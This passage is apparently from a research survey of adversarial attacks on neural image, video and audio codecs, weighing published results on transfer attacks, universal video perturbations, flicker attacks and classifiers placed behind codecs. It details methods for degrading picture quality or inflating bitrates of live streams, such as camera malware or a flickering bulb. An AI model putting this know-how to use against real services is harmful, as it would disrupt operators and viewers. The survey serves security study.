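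File size is still the objective most worth testing. The attacker needs to see only one number, the possible damage is very large, and a failed distortion attack is little evidence that a codec resists file inflation. However, the largest increases came from errors in one particular hyperprior, and a search that starts without knowledge of that network might never find them.

### What a decoded picture gives away

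A label from a classifier with 1,000 classes carries at most 10 bits of information, and it changes only when the picture crosses a boundary. To estimate a score from labels alone, Ilyas and colleagues added random noise to the picture and checked how often the chosen label still appeared near the top. Each rough score took 50 queries, which is a large part of why their label-only attack needed over 200 times as many queries as the one that used scores.

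A codec that returns the decoded picture gives the attacker far more information. The attacker can compute any measure of damage from the picture and see where the damage occurred. NES and Square Attack discard the location because they reduce the whole reply to one number. If a square in one corner helps the attack and the noise elsewhere hurts it, the number gives only the net effect.

An attack designed for codecs could use the location of changes in the reconstruction, because Madden and colleagues found that changing one patch of a picture mostly affects the same patch of the reconstruction. The attacker could divide a Kodak photograph into 24 tiles of 128 by 128 pixels, probe all of them in the same query, and score each tile separately. Each tile has only 49,152 values, so by the formula above, 10,000 queries would give a cosine of about 0.30, instead of 0.065 for the whole photograph.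 That is better than the estimate for the 224 by 224 classifier, without extra queries.

This is optimistic, because changes leak across the borders between tiles and would add noise to the estimates. Attention modules can also connect distant parts of the picture, and Bychkov and colleagues argue that a small change to the input of a generative codec can affect the whole image. But the gain is large enough to remain even with considerable leakage. This approach would not help an attacker who sees only the file size, because the file size doesn't show which tile caused a change. That attacker could send small crops one at a time instead, but each crop would need its own queries.

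### Combining a substitute with queries

Transfer attacks compute exact gradients, but of a substitute codec, while query attacks get only poor estimates of the target's gradients. Andriushchenko and colleagues describe an earlier method for attacking classifiers that combines the two approaches. It computes the gradients of several substitutes and uses queries only to estimate the target's gradient within the space those gradients span, so with 20 substitutes the attacker has 20 unknowns to estimate instead of a million.

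Suppose, for example, that the gradient of each of 20 public codecs has a cosine of only 0.1 with the gradient of the hidden codec, and the 20 gradients are otherwise unrelated to one another. If the damage is locally linear, 20 pairs of probes (40 queries) are enough to find the best mixture of these gradients, which has a cosine of $0.1 \times \sqrt{20} \approx 0.45$ with the true gradient. NES with random probes would need more than half a million queries to do as well. The gain would be smaller if the public codecs' gradients resembled each other, because extra substitutes would then add little, and there would be no gain if none of them resembled the hidden codec's gradient.

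Andriushchenko and colleagues object that counting only the queries saved leaves out the computation needed to train the substitutes. This hardly matters for codecs, since the substitutes come already trained. A substitute could also supply the starting point for the queries. If a transferred attack does even slight damage, the altered picture may already be outside the region where the codec behaves like an identity map, and queries from there would be more informative than queries around the clean picture.

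The closest anyone has come to this with neural codecs is *MALICE*, which uses only a handful of queries to choose among five surrogate models. An October 2026 survey by Lu and colleagues still describes black-box attacks on codecs as transfer from surrogates. Bychkov and colleagues had everything needed for a first attempt in a single benchmark, but ran the transfer and query experiments separately.

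## Perturbations for video codecs trained on a substitute

Two linked studies tested whether one prepared pattern can harm video codecs the attacker has never seen. *RoVISQ* (Chang, Javaheripi and colleagues, 2023) alters individual pixels, while *NetFlick* (Chang, Sheybani and colleagues, 2023) makes the whole picture flicker. In *RoVISQ*, one version of the attack reduced the picture quality of unseen codecs by 2.4 dB, and another made them produce 31% more bits. However, plain noise caused about two thirds as much quality loss and half as many extra bits. The unseen codecs were also resized copies of public designs, so the black box was again simulated.

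### How an error reaches later frames

A video codec saves most of its bits by describing how each frame differs from frames already sent. *DVC* (2018), a codec used in both studies, does this with trained networks. One network estimates the optical flow, a map of how far each pixel has moved since the previous frame. A second compresses the map, and a third uses it to turn the previous decoded frame into a prediction $\bar{x}_t$ of the current frame $x_t$. The codec then compresses only the residual $r_t = x_t - \bar{x}_t$. The receiver rebuilds the frame as $\hat{x}_t = \bar{x}_t + \hat{r}_t$, where $\hat{r}_t$ is the residual after compression.

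The codecs process frames in groups, with ten frames per group in most of these tests. They compress the first frame of each group, the I frame, as a still image, and the other frames depend on it directly or indirectly. In DVC, each later frame depends on the one before it. HLVC and FVC, the other two codecs in *RoVISQ*, use hierarchical orders in which some frames serve as references for several others.

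Damage to one decoded frame therefore enters the prediction of the next, but it doesn't have to grow. The encoder keeps its own copy of the decoded frames and computes each residual against the damaged prediction, so it can correct the error by using more bits, which makes the stream larger. Otherwise the picture stays bad. The next I frame is coded without reference to earlier frames, so it doesn't inherit their damage.

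The attacks alter every frame, so their results don't separate damage that spread between frames from damage done to each frame directly. The noise baseline in *RoVISQ* gives a better hint. Doubling the noise in DVC's I frames alone lowered the average PSNR by a further 0.72 dB on medium-resolution videos and 0.95 dB on high-resolution ones. Only one frame in ten is an I frame, so if the extra damage had not spread, those frames would have had to lose 7 to 10 dB more. Doubling the noise would account for a loss of only about 6 dB if the codec responds in proportion. Some damage therefore probably spread to other frames, assuming the averages were taken frame by frame, as is usual.

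Links between frames can also help a network recover from a perturbation. *Delving into the Temporal Challenges of Unified Video Protection* (2026) added one perturbation to every frame of a moving video and passed it through a video autoencoder, a related kind of network used in video generation. The reconstruction recovered in the later frames, but it stayed nearly black when the content was static.

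### One stored video, or any live stream

*RoVISQ*, first circulated in 2022, has three goals for attacks on the codec itself. A quality attack worsens the picture while holding the bitrate steady, so an operator who watches only network traffic notices nothing. A bandwidth attack raises the bitrate while holding the picture steady, which causes buffering or forces the service to lower the resolution. The third attack does both, by maximising

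$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{t=1}^{G}\left[R(\bar{b}_t) + \lambda D(x_t, \bar{y}_t)\right] \quad \text{with every pixel change at most } \tfrac{10}{255},$$

where $G$ is the number of frames in a group, $\bar{b}_t$ the bits for an altered frame and $\bar{y}_t$ the decoded result. This is the loss that codec training minimises. Because the sum covers a whole group, the gradient for one frame includes its effect on the frames that depend on it.

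An attacker with a stored video and the codec's weights can compute a separate perturbation for each group, using 50 steps of I-FGSM. With these perturbations, the quality attack changed the bitrate by less than 1%, and the bandwidth attack roughly doubled it with almost no change in PSNR. The printed loss functions for both attacks add the unwanted side effect to the quantity being maximised, but the results suggest that the software subtracts it.

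A live stream is harder to attack because the attacker doesn't know the content, the frame order or the quality setting, which may change with network traffic. The attacker also doesn't know where in a group the perturbation will start. Chang and colleagues therefore compute one universal perturbation $\Phi$, as long as a group, by maximising an average:

$$\max_{\lVert\Phi\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{X,k,\lambda,\tau}\left[\mathcal{L}\big(X + \Gamma(\Phi,\tau);\,k,\lambda\big)\right].$$

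Here $X$ is a group of frames from a public training video, $k$ is one of three frame orders, and $\lambda$ is one of four quality settings. The function $\Gamma$ moves the first $\tau$ frames of the perturbation to the end. Drawing $\tau$ at random in training makes the perturbation work from any starting point. The attacker runs the training once and afterwards only has to add $\Phi$ to the stream, for example through malware on the camera.

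### Six unseen codecs

The black-box test used six codecs, two derived from each of DVC, HLVC and FVC. Chang and colleagues changed the number of layers and filters in each design and trained the new versions from scratch. In the first DVC version, for instance, the motion estimator went from 20 layers to 15 and from 64 filters per layer to 56. Each version kept the frame order and training set-up of its parent. Although the weights were new, every target belonged to the same family as a public codec.

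The paper describes the substitute only as an open-source codec. It may have been all three parent codecs, because the training runs over three frame orders and each parent uses a different one. The results would fit this, since PSNR fell by between 2.31 and 2.49 dB on all six targets. The two DVC versions lost slightly less than the others, which would be surprising if DVC alone had been the substitute.

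The table shows averages on the medium-resolution videos, the only ones in the black-box test. The first column is for the quality attack and the second for the bandwidth attack. Noise is not designed for either attack, so its two figures come from the same test.

| Input | Change in PSNR | Change in bitrate |
|---|---|---|
| Made for one video, known codecs | −3.70 dB | +102% |
| Universal, known codecs | −3.13 dB | +42% |
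| Universal, unseen neural codecs | −2.41 dB | +31% |
| Noise, unseen neural codecs | −1.62 dB | +17% |
| Universal, H.265 | −3.47 dB | +78% |
| Noise, H.265 | −1.71 dB | +62% |
| Universal, H.264 | −3.19 dB | +65% |
| Noise, H.264 | −1.31 dB | +46% |

Chang and colleagues report that the quality attack is only 0.41 dB weaker when the codec is unknown, and conclude that the perturbations can attack "any arbitrary video compression model". But their white-box average includes two sets of videos that the black-box average does not, and the attack was weaker on those. On the same videos, the gap is 0.72 dB. The universal quality attack reduced quality by 1.5 dB more than the noise baseline on known codecs and by 0.8 dB more on unseen ones, so it kept about half of its advantage over noise. The bandwidth attack kept a little more than half.

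That is good transfer compared with the still-image distortion attacks, and training on many videos and settings may have helped. But on unseen codecs, the quality attack also raised the bitrate by about 19%, so it would no longer go unnoticed by an operator who monitors traffic.

### Codec failure or a noisy input?

The perturbation also works on H.264 and H.265, two conventional standards without trained networks, which suggests that it doesn't depend on a weakness of neural codecs. *RoVISQ* describes the attack as less effective on them, but its figures show larger PSNR losses than on the unseen neural codecs, both in total and beyond what noise causes. The comparison is imperfect because a codec that starts from better picture quality loses more decibels to the same error, and the paper doesn't give the starting quality of these codecs. Even so, Chang and colleagues conclude that the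 perturbation targets basic properties that all these codecs share.

One such property may be that the codecs reproduce what they receive. *RoVISQ* measures distortion against the clean video, so a perturbation that passes through the codec unchanged counts as damage. The original DVC reproduced the clean test videos at 31.24 dB. If the unseen codecs did about as well and the squared errors add up, a loss of 2.41 dB requires an extra error of about 6 steps on the 0-to-255 scale. The 3.52 dB loss from the attacks made for single videos on DVC requires about 8 steps. The attacker could change each value by up to 10 steps, so the codecs could have damped the perturbation and still produced all these PSNR figures.

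ΔPSNR would settle this, but *RoVISQ* doesn't report the average strength of its perturbations. The noise was at least as strong as the attack, since its standard deviation was 10 steps, the most the attack could change any value. So either the pattern survives compression better than noise does or the codecs amplify it, and the published numbers don't show which.

The bitrate figures are stronger evidence of harm, because the operator has to store or send the extra bits whatever their cause. But noise alone caused most of the increase on H.265, and putting a denoising network before the original DVC reduced the universal attack's bitrate increase from 35.7% to 21.8%. As with *MALICE*, much of the damage seems to come from added detail.

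A change of 10 steps is also easier to see than the typical 2.5 steps in Chen and Ma's still-image attacks. Chang and colleagues call their perturbations invisible based on a side-by-side picture. They also asked 55 volunteers to rate the noise in video clips, and 61.1% of the ratings for the combined attack were the worst possible, while 82.2% of those for clean clips were the best. But none of the three kinds of clip in the survey was an altered video that hadn't been through the codec, so the ratings can't show how much of the visible noise was already in the input.

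### A flickering lamp

*NetFlick* uses far simpler patterns. It adds one offset per colour channel to each whole frame, so a universal pattern for a ten-frame group has only 30 numbers. An attacker could produce it with a coloured light bulb in the same room as the camera.

The idea comes from Pony, Naeh and Mannor (2020), in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks*, who used flicker to fool video classifiers. *NetFlick* adds the codec's bitrate and distortion to the objective and keeps two of their penalties, one on the size of the offsets and one on how abruptly they change:

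$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{thick}} = \frac{\lVert\Delta\rVert_2^2}{3T}, \qquad \mathcal{R}_{\text{rough}} = \frac{1}{3T}\left(\left\lVert\frac{\partial\Delta}{\partial t}\right\rVert_2^2 + \left\lVert\frac{\partial^2\Delta}{\partial t^2}\right\rVert_2^2\right),$$

where $\Delta$ holds the offsets for $T$ frames. For live streams, Chang and colleagues train one pattern on public videos with the random shifts from *RoVISQ*, which makes it independent of content and timing.

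Flicker is hard for a codec like DVC to handle because optical flow describes movement, and moving pixels can't reproduce a sudden change in the brightness of the whole picture, so the change ends up in the residual. On unseen codecs, the universal pattern lowered PSNR by an average of 13.01 dB and multiplied the bitrate by 2.34, compared with 10.47 dB and 1.6 for random flicker.

Chang and colleagues don't name the unseen codecs or say how they differ from DVC. The bitrate figure is also odd, because the attack with full knowledge of DVC and of each video increased the bitrate by at most 2.23 times, less than the average for the attacker who knew neither. The unseen codecs may have used fewer bits to begin with or been more fragile than DVC, and in either case the result can't measure how well the attack transferred.

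The PSNR loss is even weaker evidence that the codecs failed. A codec that reproduced the flicker perfectly would score badly against the flicker-free original, because every pixel would have the wrong brightness. Random offsets between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ have a mean square of $\epsilon^2/3$, while a pattern that always uses the full limit has $\epsilon^2$, which is 4.8 dB more. The trained pattern reduced PSNR by only 2.5 dB more than random flicker did. That difference could come from using more of the permitted range, without exploiting anything in the codec.

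Chang and colleagues took their limit of 0.2 from the earlier flicker attack by Pony and colleagues, who measured pixel values from −1 to 1. On that scale, 0.2 is about 25 steps out of 255, and on the 0-to-1 scale of *RoVISQ* it would be 51. A viewer would probably notice either, but might attribute the flicker to the lighting. Universal patterns also need much stronger flicker than patterns made for a single video. For the main classifier that Pony and colleagues attacked, the average offset rose from 1% of the pixel range to 18% when the pattern had to work on any video without synchronisation.

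The test with a real bulb avoids part of the measurement problem. The flicker lowered PSNR by up to 6.5 dB and raised the bitrate by up to 1.6 times, compared with frames of the same type before the attack began. A camera doesn't record the same moment both with and without flicker, so this PSNR presumably compares the codec's output with the flickering video it received. If so, the loss reflects the codec's own errors. However, Chang and colleagues report no control with random flicker from the same bulb.

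### The classifier behind the codec

Both studies also attacked classifiers that recognise hand gestures in the decoded video. The table gives the percentage of videos that the attacks made each classifier mislabel. The ranges cover four quality settings and two substitute classifiers.

| Attack | SlowFast | TPN | I3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RoVISQ*, made for one video, known classifier | 96.8 | 97.3 | 97.0 |
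| *RoVISQ*, universal, known classifier | 83.6 | 82.6 | 86.5 |
| *RoVISQ*, universal, unseen classifier | 73.2–82.4 | 71.3–82.4 | 70.4–83.3 |
| *NetFlick*, made for one video, known classifier | 96.3 | 97.2 | 98.1 |
| *NetFlick*, universal, unseen classifier | 83.3 | 86.1 | 85.1 |

Most of the drop comes from using one pattern for every video, and comparatively little comes from not knowing the classifier. These figures provide almost no evidence about hidden codecs, because only the classifier was unknown. The codec was DVC, which the attacker had used to prepare the pattern.

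In *RoVISQ*, success rose at lighter compression settings, which fits an attack whose perturbation passes through the codec to the classifier. Two earlier black-box attacks on video classifiers, not designed for codecs, succeeded only 6% to 60% of the time after compression and did worst at the heaviest setting. But lighter compression also made the quality attack on the codec stronger, so the trend doesn't rule out codec damage as a cause. Chang and colleagues report no test of the classifiers on videos attacked with the codec objective alone, which could have checked for this.

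### Newer video codecs

No one appears to have published in 2025 or 2026 a transfer test on DCVC, the best-known family of newer neural video codecs. The attacks in Lu and colleagues' October 2026 survey mainly target still-image codecs, and Bychkov and colleagues benchmark only image codecs. *On the Robustness of Neural-Enhanced Video Streaming against Adversarial Attacks* concerns a different threat, in which a manipulated codec harms the network that sharpens the picture at the receiver.

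The older results are a poor guide to these codecs. *DiffVC-RT* (2026) explains that DVC subtracts a prediction and compresses the residual, whereas DCVC codecs give the network context from earlier frames and use it to determine what is new. Later versions pass on internal features as well as decoded pictures, according to *ReLViC* (2026). DCVC-RT, introduced in *Towards Practical Real-Time Neural Video Compression* (2025), encodes about 125 frames per second and compresses each frame into a single latent, without separate streams for motion and residual. An attack transferred from DVC to DCVC-RT would have to work across a much larger difference in architecture than a change from 20 layers to 15.

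DCVC-RT is known to be fragile in other ways. *Semantic-Aware Neural Video Codec for Error-Resilient Low-Latency Transmission* (2026) found that its picture quality collapses when the network loses even a few packets. *MLVC* (Pärnamaa, Lumiste and colleagues, 2026) found that small numerical differences between the sender's and receiver's chips can corrupt the video completely. In both cases the two sides hold different versions of the earlier frames, and the encoder lacks the information to correct the difference. An adversarial perturbation alters the input but leaves both sides with the same earlier frames, so these failures don't show that DCVC-RT is vulnerable to such perturbations.

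They do show how much newer codecs rely on long chains of frames. Pärnamaa and colleagues call an I frame every 64 frames a short interval, while *RoVISQ* uses one every 10 or 11. An error that the encoder failed to correct could therefore last about six times as long.

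## Attacks on classifiers that sit behind an unknown codec

The two video studies attacked classifiers through a known codec. When the codec is hidden, an attack computed for one bitrate setting still fools the classifier at neighbouring settings of the same codec, but has almost no effect at distant ones. Attackers do much better if they can run the hidden codec and train an imitation of it, and much worse if they target only the codec and hope that the classifier fails as a side effect. All of these tests again simulated the secrecy.

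### The attack with full knowledge

Sui and colleagues placed a neural codec in front of ResNet-20, a small image classifier, and used CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32 by 32 pixel pictures in ten classes. With $g$ for compression followed by decompression, $f_i$ for the probability the classifier gives to class $i$, and $y$ for the correct label, the attacker looks for a change $\delta$ such that

$$\arg\max_i f_i\big(g(x+\delta)\big) \neq y, \qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon.$$

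The attacker always knows the classifier, and only the codec varies. The table shows PGD attacks on Cheng2020 by an attacker who has the codec's weights. The classifier is 91.25% accurate on clean, uncompressed images.

| Quality setting attacked | Limit, in steps out of 255 | Accuracy through the codec | Accuracy on the same pictures without the codec |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 4 | 35.6% | 91.8% |
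| 1 | 16 | 18.8% | 84.9% |
| 6 (highest) | 4 | 32.5% | 78.0% |
| 6 | 16 | 5.5% | 46.4% |

At setting 1, the altered pictures have little effect on the classifier until the codec has processed them. The attack therefore works mostly by targeting the codec, making it produce errors that mislead the classifier. At setting 6, where the codec reproduces its input more faithfully, the altered pictures also mislead the classifier even before the codec processes them.

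### When the setting is different

Sui and colleagues then ran each attack through the other settings. The table gives the classifier's accuracy, in percent, with a limit of 4 steps.

| Attack computed for | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 | Target 4 | Target 5 | Target 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting 1 | 35.6 | 57.5 | 68.6 | 79.3 | 84.5 | 87.2 |
| Setting 2 | 43.7 | 37.9 | 58.1 | 76.1 | 83.0 | 85.7 |
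| Setting 3 | 45.9 | 46.2 | 35.8 | 69.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| Setting 4 | 48.7 | 56.9 | 58.2 | 37.3 | 53.8 | 66.3 |
| Setting 5 | 49.2 | 59.3 | 62.4 | 47.8 | 34.8 | 41.0 |
| Setting 6 | 49.6 | 60.2 | 65.1 | 58.0 | 39.1 | 32.5 |

Heavy compression probably causes most of the errors at setting 1, where the attack for setting 6 leaves only 49.6% accuracy, so this result is weak evidence that attacks transfer more easily from high settings to low ones. Cheng2020 reduces a 32 by 32 picture to a latent of 2 by 2 positions, and Sui and colleagues don't report the classifier's accuracy on unattacked pictures after compression. If attacks never help the classifier, that accuracy must be at least the highest number in each column, which rises from about 50% at setting 1 to 87% at setting 6. Doubling both the limit and the number of attack steps lowered the 49.6% only to 47.9%, which also suggests that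 the attack caused few of the errors.

Attacks made at either extreme probably fail at the other. The white-box result at setting 1 also looks less impressive, because the attack may have lowered the classifier's accuracy by only about 14 points, with compression causing the rest of the drop.

Unlike these classifier attacks, distortion attacks made at low bitrates stayed effective at higher ones in the benchmark by Bychkov and colleagues. The classifier's accuracy without the codec suggests that a classifier attack made for setting 1 relies on errors the codec makes at low bitrates, so the classifier can still recognize the image when the codec runs at setting 6.

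### Choosing which settings to attack

An attacker who doesn't know the setting can attack several substitutes at once, but a codec's bitrate can take any value and each extra substitute costs time. Sui and colleagues propose a way to choose a few good ones. The attacker trains substitutes at several settings, attacks each, and measures the classifier's error rate when each attack goes through every other substitute. A polynomial curve $P_q(t)$ fitted to these results then estimates the error rate at any target setting $t$ for an attack made at setting $q$. Each combination of $K$ settings gets a saliency score,

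$$S(q_1,\ldots,q_K) = \int_{t_{\min}}^{t_{\max}} \max_k P_{q_k}(t)\,dt,$$

which is the area under the highest of its curves. The attacker picks the combination with the largest area and computes one change against all its members together.

Sui and colleagues compared pairs chosen this way with random pairs. They trained the substitutes at different bitrates from the targets. The table gives the classifier's average accuracy over all target settings, so lower numbers are better for the attacker.

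| Codec and attack | Limit | Random pair | Chosen pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng2020, PGD | 4 | 53.3% | 46.8% |
| Cheng2020, PGD | 8 | 43.6% | 36.1% |
| Cheng2020, PGD | 16 | 37.5% | 30.4% |
| Hyperprior, one-step attack | 4 | 67.8% | 60.3% |
| Hyperprior, one-step attack | 8 | 59.6% | 50.9% |

When attacks were transferred from Cheng2020 to the hyperprior codec, chosen pairs beat random ones by a similar margin, between 6.5 and 8.2 points. Both attacks in this comparison were transferred, so the margin doesn't measure how much the change of architecture reduced their success.

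The gain on Cheng2020 came entirely from the higher settings. With a limit of 4, accuracy at setting 6 fell from 58.0% with random pairs to 40.5% with the chosen pair, but at setting 1 the chosen pair did slightly worse. In the matrix above, attacking setting 5 alone leaves an average accuracy of 51.9% at the other five settings, slightly lower than with a random pair. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from avoiding low settings and that a simpler rule might work nearly as well, though the comparison is rough because the matrix used different substitutes.

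### Why compression can help either side

Let $m(x)$ be the classifier's margin, meaning its score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other. The label is wrong when the margin is negative. For a small change, and ignoring the jumps that rounding causes,

$$m\big(g(x+\delta)\big) \approx m\big(g(x)\big) + \nabla m\big(g(x)\big)^{\top} J_g\,\delta,$$

where the matrix $J_g$ describes how each output pixel responds to each input pixel. Compression protects the classifier if $J_g$ shrinks the harmful part of $\delta$. It helps the attacker if $m(g(x))$ is smaller than $m(x)$, because the compressed picture then starts closer to the decision boundary, where the label changes. Both can happen to the same picture.

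*A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy, 2016) found that JPEG often reversed small one-step attacks but failed against larger ones. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested the protective effect of neural codecs placed in front of ResNet50, a larger classifier, on ImageNet. It reports the percentage of pictures labelled correctly, with a limit of 8 steps, separately for several kinds of attacker. CRDR is a codec whose adjustable "realism" setting makes it invent plausible texture where compression has removed the original.

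| Codec | No attack | Attack on the classifier, ignoring the codec | Attack on the codec alone | Attack on both, with a trained imitation of the codec | Attack on both, with the codec's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELIC | 60.0 | 57.6 | 51.6 | 5.0 | 9.0 |
| HiFiC | 61.5 | 56.8 | 55.4 | 8.0 | 6.7 |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.0 | 44.1 | 37.0 | 12.1 | 8.6 |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.7 | 57.4 | 49.4 | 26.6 | 23.9 |
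| JPEG | 70.3 | 60.8 | 64.8 | 0.2 | 5.2 |

The neural codecs removed most of the effect of the attack that didn't account for them, but they also made the classifier much less accurate. Compared with ResNet50's accuracy of about 80% on uncompressed pictures, ELIC alone caused more errors than the attack added.

Neural codecs that preserve more detail also preserve more of an attack. Hurtik and Sochor (2026), in *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression*, altered face photographs without using the codec or the face-recognition model. One attack, which removed fine detail and added crafted noise of up to about 15 steps, lowered the similarity between altered and original faces by 0.37 on a scale where identical faces score 1. After compression to 1,024 bytes, the attack lowered similarity by 0.07 with JPEG 2000 and by 0.35 with JPEG AI. However, they tested JPEG AI on only 300 pictures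 and two of the four recognition models. JPEG 2000 also badly damages faces on its own, which leaves less similarity for the attack to remove.

### Compression as an amplifier

*Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (Evans, Jandu and colleagues, 2026) studies the case where compression helps the attacker. It tests only JPEG and two compression methods based on linear algebra, not neural codecs. In this setup, the attacker alters the picture after compression rather than before, so the codec cannot protect the classifier by removing the change.

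Their most striking result is for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, which is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. Accuracy was 79.26% on clean pictures, 23.38% after a one-step attack, and 8.46% when JPEG came before the attack. With JPEG after the attack, accuracy recovered to 45.86%. However, in another of their tables, accuracy after the one-step attack without JPEG is 10.03%, which would mean JPEG lowered it by less than 2 points. When they varied the perturbation limit from 0.02 to 0.08 of the pixel range, JPEG lowered accuracy by a further 0.7 to 3.9 points. In one comparison with PGD, accuracy was higher with JPEG (4.73%) than without it (0.01%).

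The evidence for the effect looks stronger on six classifiers trained to resist attacks, where compressing first lowered accuracy under PGD by a further 4.5 to 8.2 points. JPEG alone could account for some of that drop, but Evans and colleagues don't report how much it lowers those classifiers' accuracy without an attack.

Evans and colleagues also tested the space around 100 correctly labelled pictures by compressing and then classifying a grid of points near each one. As JPEG quality fell from 95 to 10, the classifier labelled fewer of these points correctly and its average margin shrank. This is better evidence about the pipeline that Sui and colleagues attacked, because the pictures are altered before compression. Evans and colleagues support it with a proposition that the distance to the nearest error is at most $m(C(x))/(L_f L_C)$, where $m$ is the margin, $C$ is the compressor, and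 $L_f$ and $L_C$ limit how fast the classifier and the compressor can change. The inequality should be reversed, because limits on the rate of change guarantee a minimum distance to the nearest error. A smaller margin therefore weakens the guarantee but doesn't prove that an error is nearby.

Räber and colleagues provide the closest evidence for neural codecs. They argue that a classifier is easier to fool when reconstructions are unrealistic, because they look unlike the images it was trained on. After 400 white-box steps with a perturbation limit of 4, the accuracy of a classifier behind CRDR was 7.7% at low realism and 19.2% at high realism. Accuracy before the attack was also higher at high realism, but a larger share of it survived (31% against 17%). HiFiC, which also invents texture, is one of the most fragile codecs in the benchmark by Bychkov and colleagues, so a codec that is easy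 to distort may still protect a classifier fairly well.

### Running the codec without seeing inside it

The attack using the trained imitation in the table above is the most worrying for anyone who relies on keeping a codec secret. Räber and colleagues trained a U-Net, a common type of image-to-image network, to reproduce the codec's output. At each attack step, they ran the image through the real codec, then used the imitation to compute the gradient. The attacker needs to be able to run the codec but doesn't need access to its weights.

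The attack using the imitation codec reduced the accuracy of the classifier behind ELIC to 5.0%, lower than the attack with the real gradients. The comparison favours the imitation because its attack ran for 100 steps and the other for only 10, but the imitation clearly gave useful gradient directions. An attack that assumed the codec returns its input unchanged, which needs no training, still reduced accuracy to 27.2%.

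The attacker still had the classifier's weights and could run the codec freely. Räber and colleagues trained each imitation on the pictures they later attacked, so a real attacker might do worse on new ones. The method may not help much against the codec itself, because an imitation trained on ordinary pictures and mild noise can learn what the codec normally does without learning the rare patterns the codec amplifies.

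With the hyperprior codec, real gradients left accuracy almost unchanged at 78.7%, while the imitation reduced it to 0.02%. Räber and colleagues found that random noise worked as well as the real gradients, so those gradients carried no useful information. Chen and Ma successfully attacked the same codec design with gradients, so the problem is probably in the software used for this test.

### Reaching only the codec

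Some attackers may know nothing about the classifier and have only a codec to attack. Bychkov and colleagues tested this by attacking codecs and measuring the effect on three vision models: ResNet50 for classification, YOLO11 for object detection, and Depth Anything V2 for depth estimation. They conclude that classification and depth estimation are robust but detection suffers significantly more.

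The paper's table hardly supports the contrast. It covers 38 codec variants but not JPEG AI. The summary below uses F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both false alarms and misses.

| | Classification | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in F1 | −0.016 | −0.013 |
| Average size of the change, ignoring its sign | 0.024 | 0.029 |
| Variants where F1 rose under attack | 13 | 14 |
| Largest drop | −0.151 | −0.173 |

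The two largest drops come from the biggest version of QRes-VAE, which also caused the largest depth error. On the other two versions, detection improved under attack. Bychkov and colleagues say that attacks made on ELIC hurt classification most, but accuracy rose on two of the three ELIC variants. The best evidence that detection suffers more is that the overlap between predicted and true object outlines fell for most variants, though by only 0.019 on average. The table has no error margins, so many of the small changes could be due to chance.

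The test may also understate the danger. It averages over all the attacks, strong and weak, and uses the objective that rewards noise the codec erases. It is also unclear whether the vision models received compressed pictures, because the text describes reconstructions but the formula passes the attacked picture straight to the model.

Räber and colleagues ran a similar attack, apparently with the same objective, that did more damage. Behind ELIC, the classifier lost 8.4 points at a limit of 8 steps and 23.6 points at 16. In the four neural codec settings in the table, the attack also did more damage than one that targeted the classifier and ignored the codec. However, they did not test plain noise as a control, and it might have done some of the same damage.

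An attacker with access only to the codec can thus cause some extra errors but cannot choose which wrong label results, and needs a fragile codec or a fairly visible change to cause many errors. Both studies gave this attacker the codec's weights. If the codec were hidden, the attack would first have to transfer to it and then happen to confuse a classifier that was not used to design the attack.

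## Neural audio codecs as targets and as channels

Almost all published attacks involving neural audio codecs use the codec as a channel. A change designed in one codec's latent space often survives compression by others, including codecs the attacker never used. But nobody appears to have published an attack that makes a neural audio codec itself produce bad sound, with or without access to its weights. The closest evidence comes from speech denoisers, where an inaudible attack that ruins one network's output has no effect on the others. The neural codecs tested were all public, so any secrecy was again simulated.

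### Residual vector quantization

Image codecs usually round each latent value separately. EnCodec, the audio codec introduced in *High Fidelity Neural Audio Compression* (2022), instead replaces each vector of latent values with the nearest entry in a learned table. Its encoder produces 75 of these vectors, each with 128 values, per second of audio sampled at 24 kHz. For each vector, the codec stores only a code, the position of that entry in the table.

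A single table would need far too many entries. *SoundStream* (2021), which describes an earlier codec, uses the example of 6,000 bits per second. At 75 vectors per second, that leaves 80 bits for each vector, so one table would need $2^{80}$ entries, or about $10^{24}$. Residual vector quantization (RVQ) uses a sequence of small tables instead. Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026) write it as follows in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, where $r_1$ is the encoder's output and $\mathcal{C}_k$ is table $k$:

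$$q_k = \arg\min_{e \in \mathcal{C}_k} \lVert r_k - e \rVert_2, \qquad r_{k+1} = r_k - q_k.$$

Each table thus describes the error left by the earlier tables, and the decoder receives the sum of the chosen entries. EnCodec has 32 tables of 1,024 entries each, according to *EnCodecMAE* (2023). Each code takes 10 bits, so eight tables provide the 80 bits with only 8,192 stored entries. All 32 tables give 24 kilobits per second (kbps).

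Later tables add finer detail, as *High-Fidelity Audio Compression with Improved RVQGAN* (2023) found for DAC, another widely used codec. Leaving them out lowers the bitrate, and one network can learn to work with any number of tables. This helps an attacker who knows the codec but not its bitrate, because the encoder, decoder and first tables are the same at every bitrate, unlike in many image codecs.

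A small change in the sound can change a code when a latent vector lies near the boundary between two table entries. Suppose the latent is a single number and the first table contains only 0 and 1. A value of 0.49 is assigned the entry 0, leaving a residual of 0.49, while a value of 0.51 is assigned the entry 1, leaving −0.49. The next table is applied to these very different residuals, so the later codes will probably change too. In both cases the chosen entries still add up to nearly the original value, so the decoded sound hardly changes.

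Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) measured this instability in *Analyzing and Mitigating Inconsistency in Discrete Audio Tokens*. They encoded short segments of speech twice, once alone and once as part of the full recording, and counted how many codes matched. With EnCodec, 61% of the codes from the first three tables matched. Their averages for six, eight and eleven tables imply that about 33% matched in tables 4 to 6, 20% in tables 7 and 8, and 12% in tables 9 to 11. Across eight tables, DAC matched on 39% of codes and FunCodec on only 7%. Listeners can hardly tell the two reconstructions apart, so a flipped code does not by itself damage the sound.

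### An attack built in EnCodec's latent space

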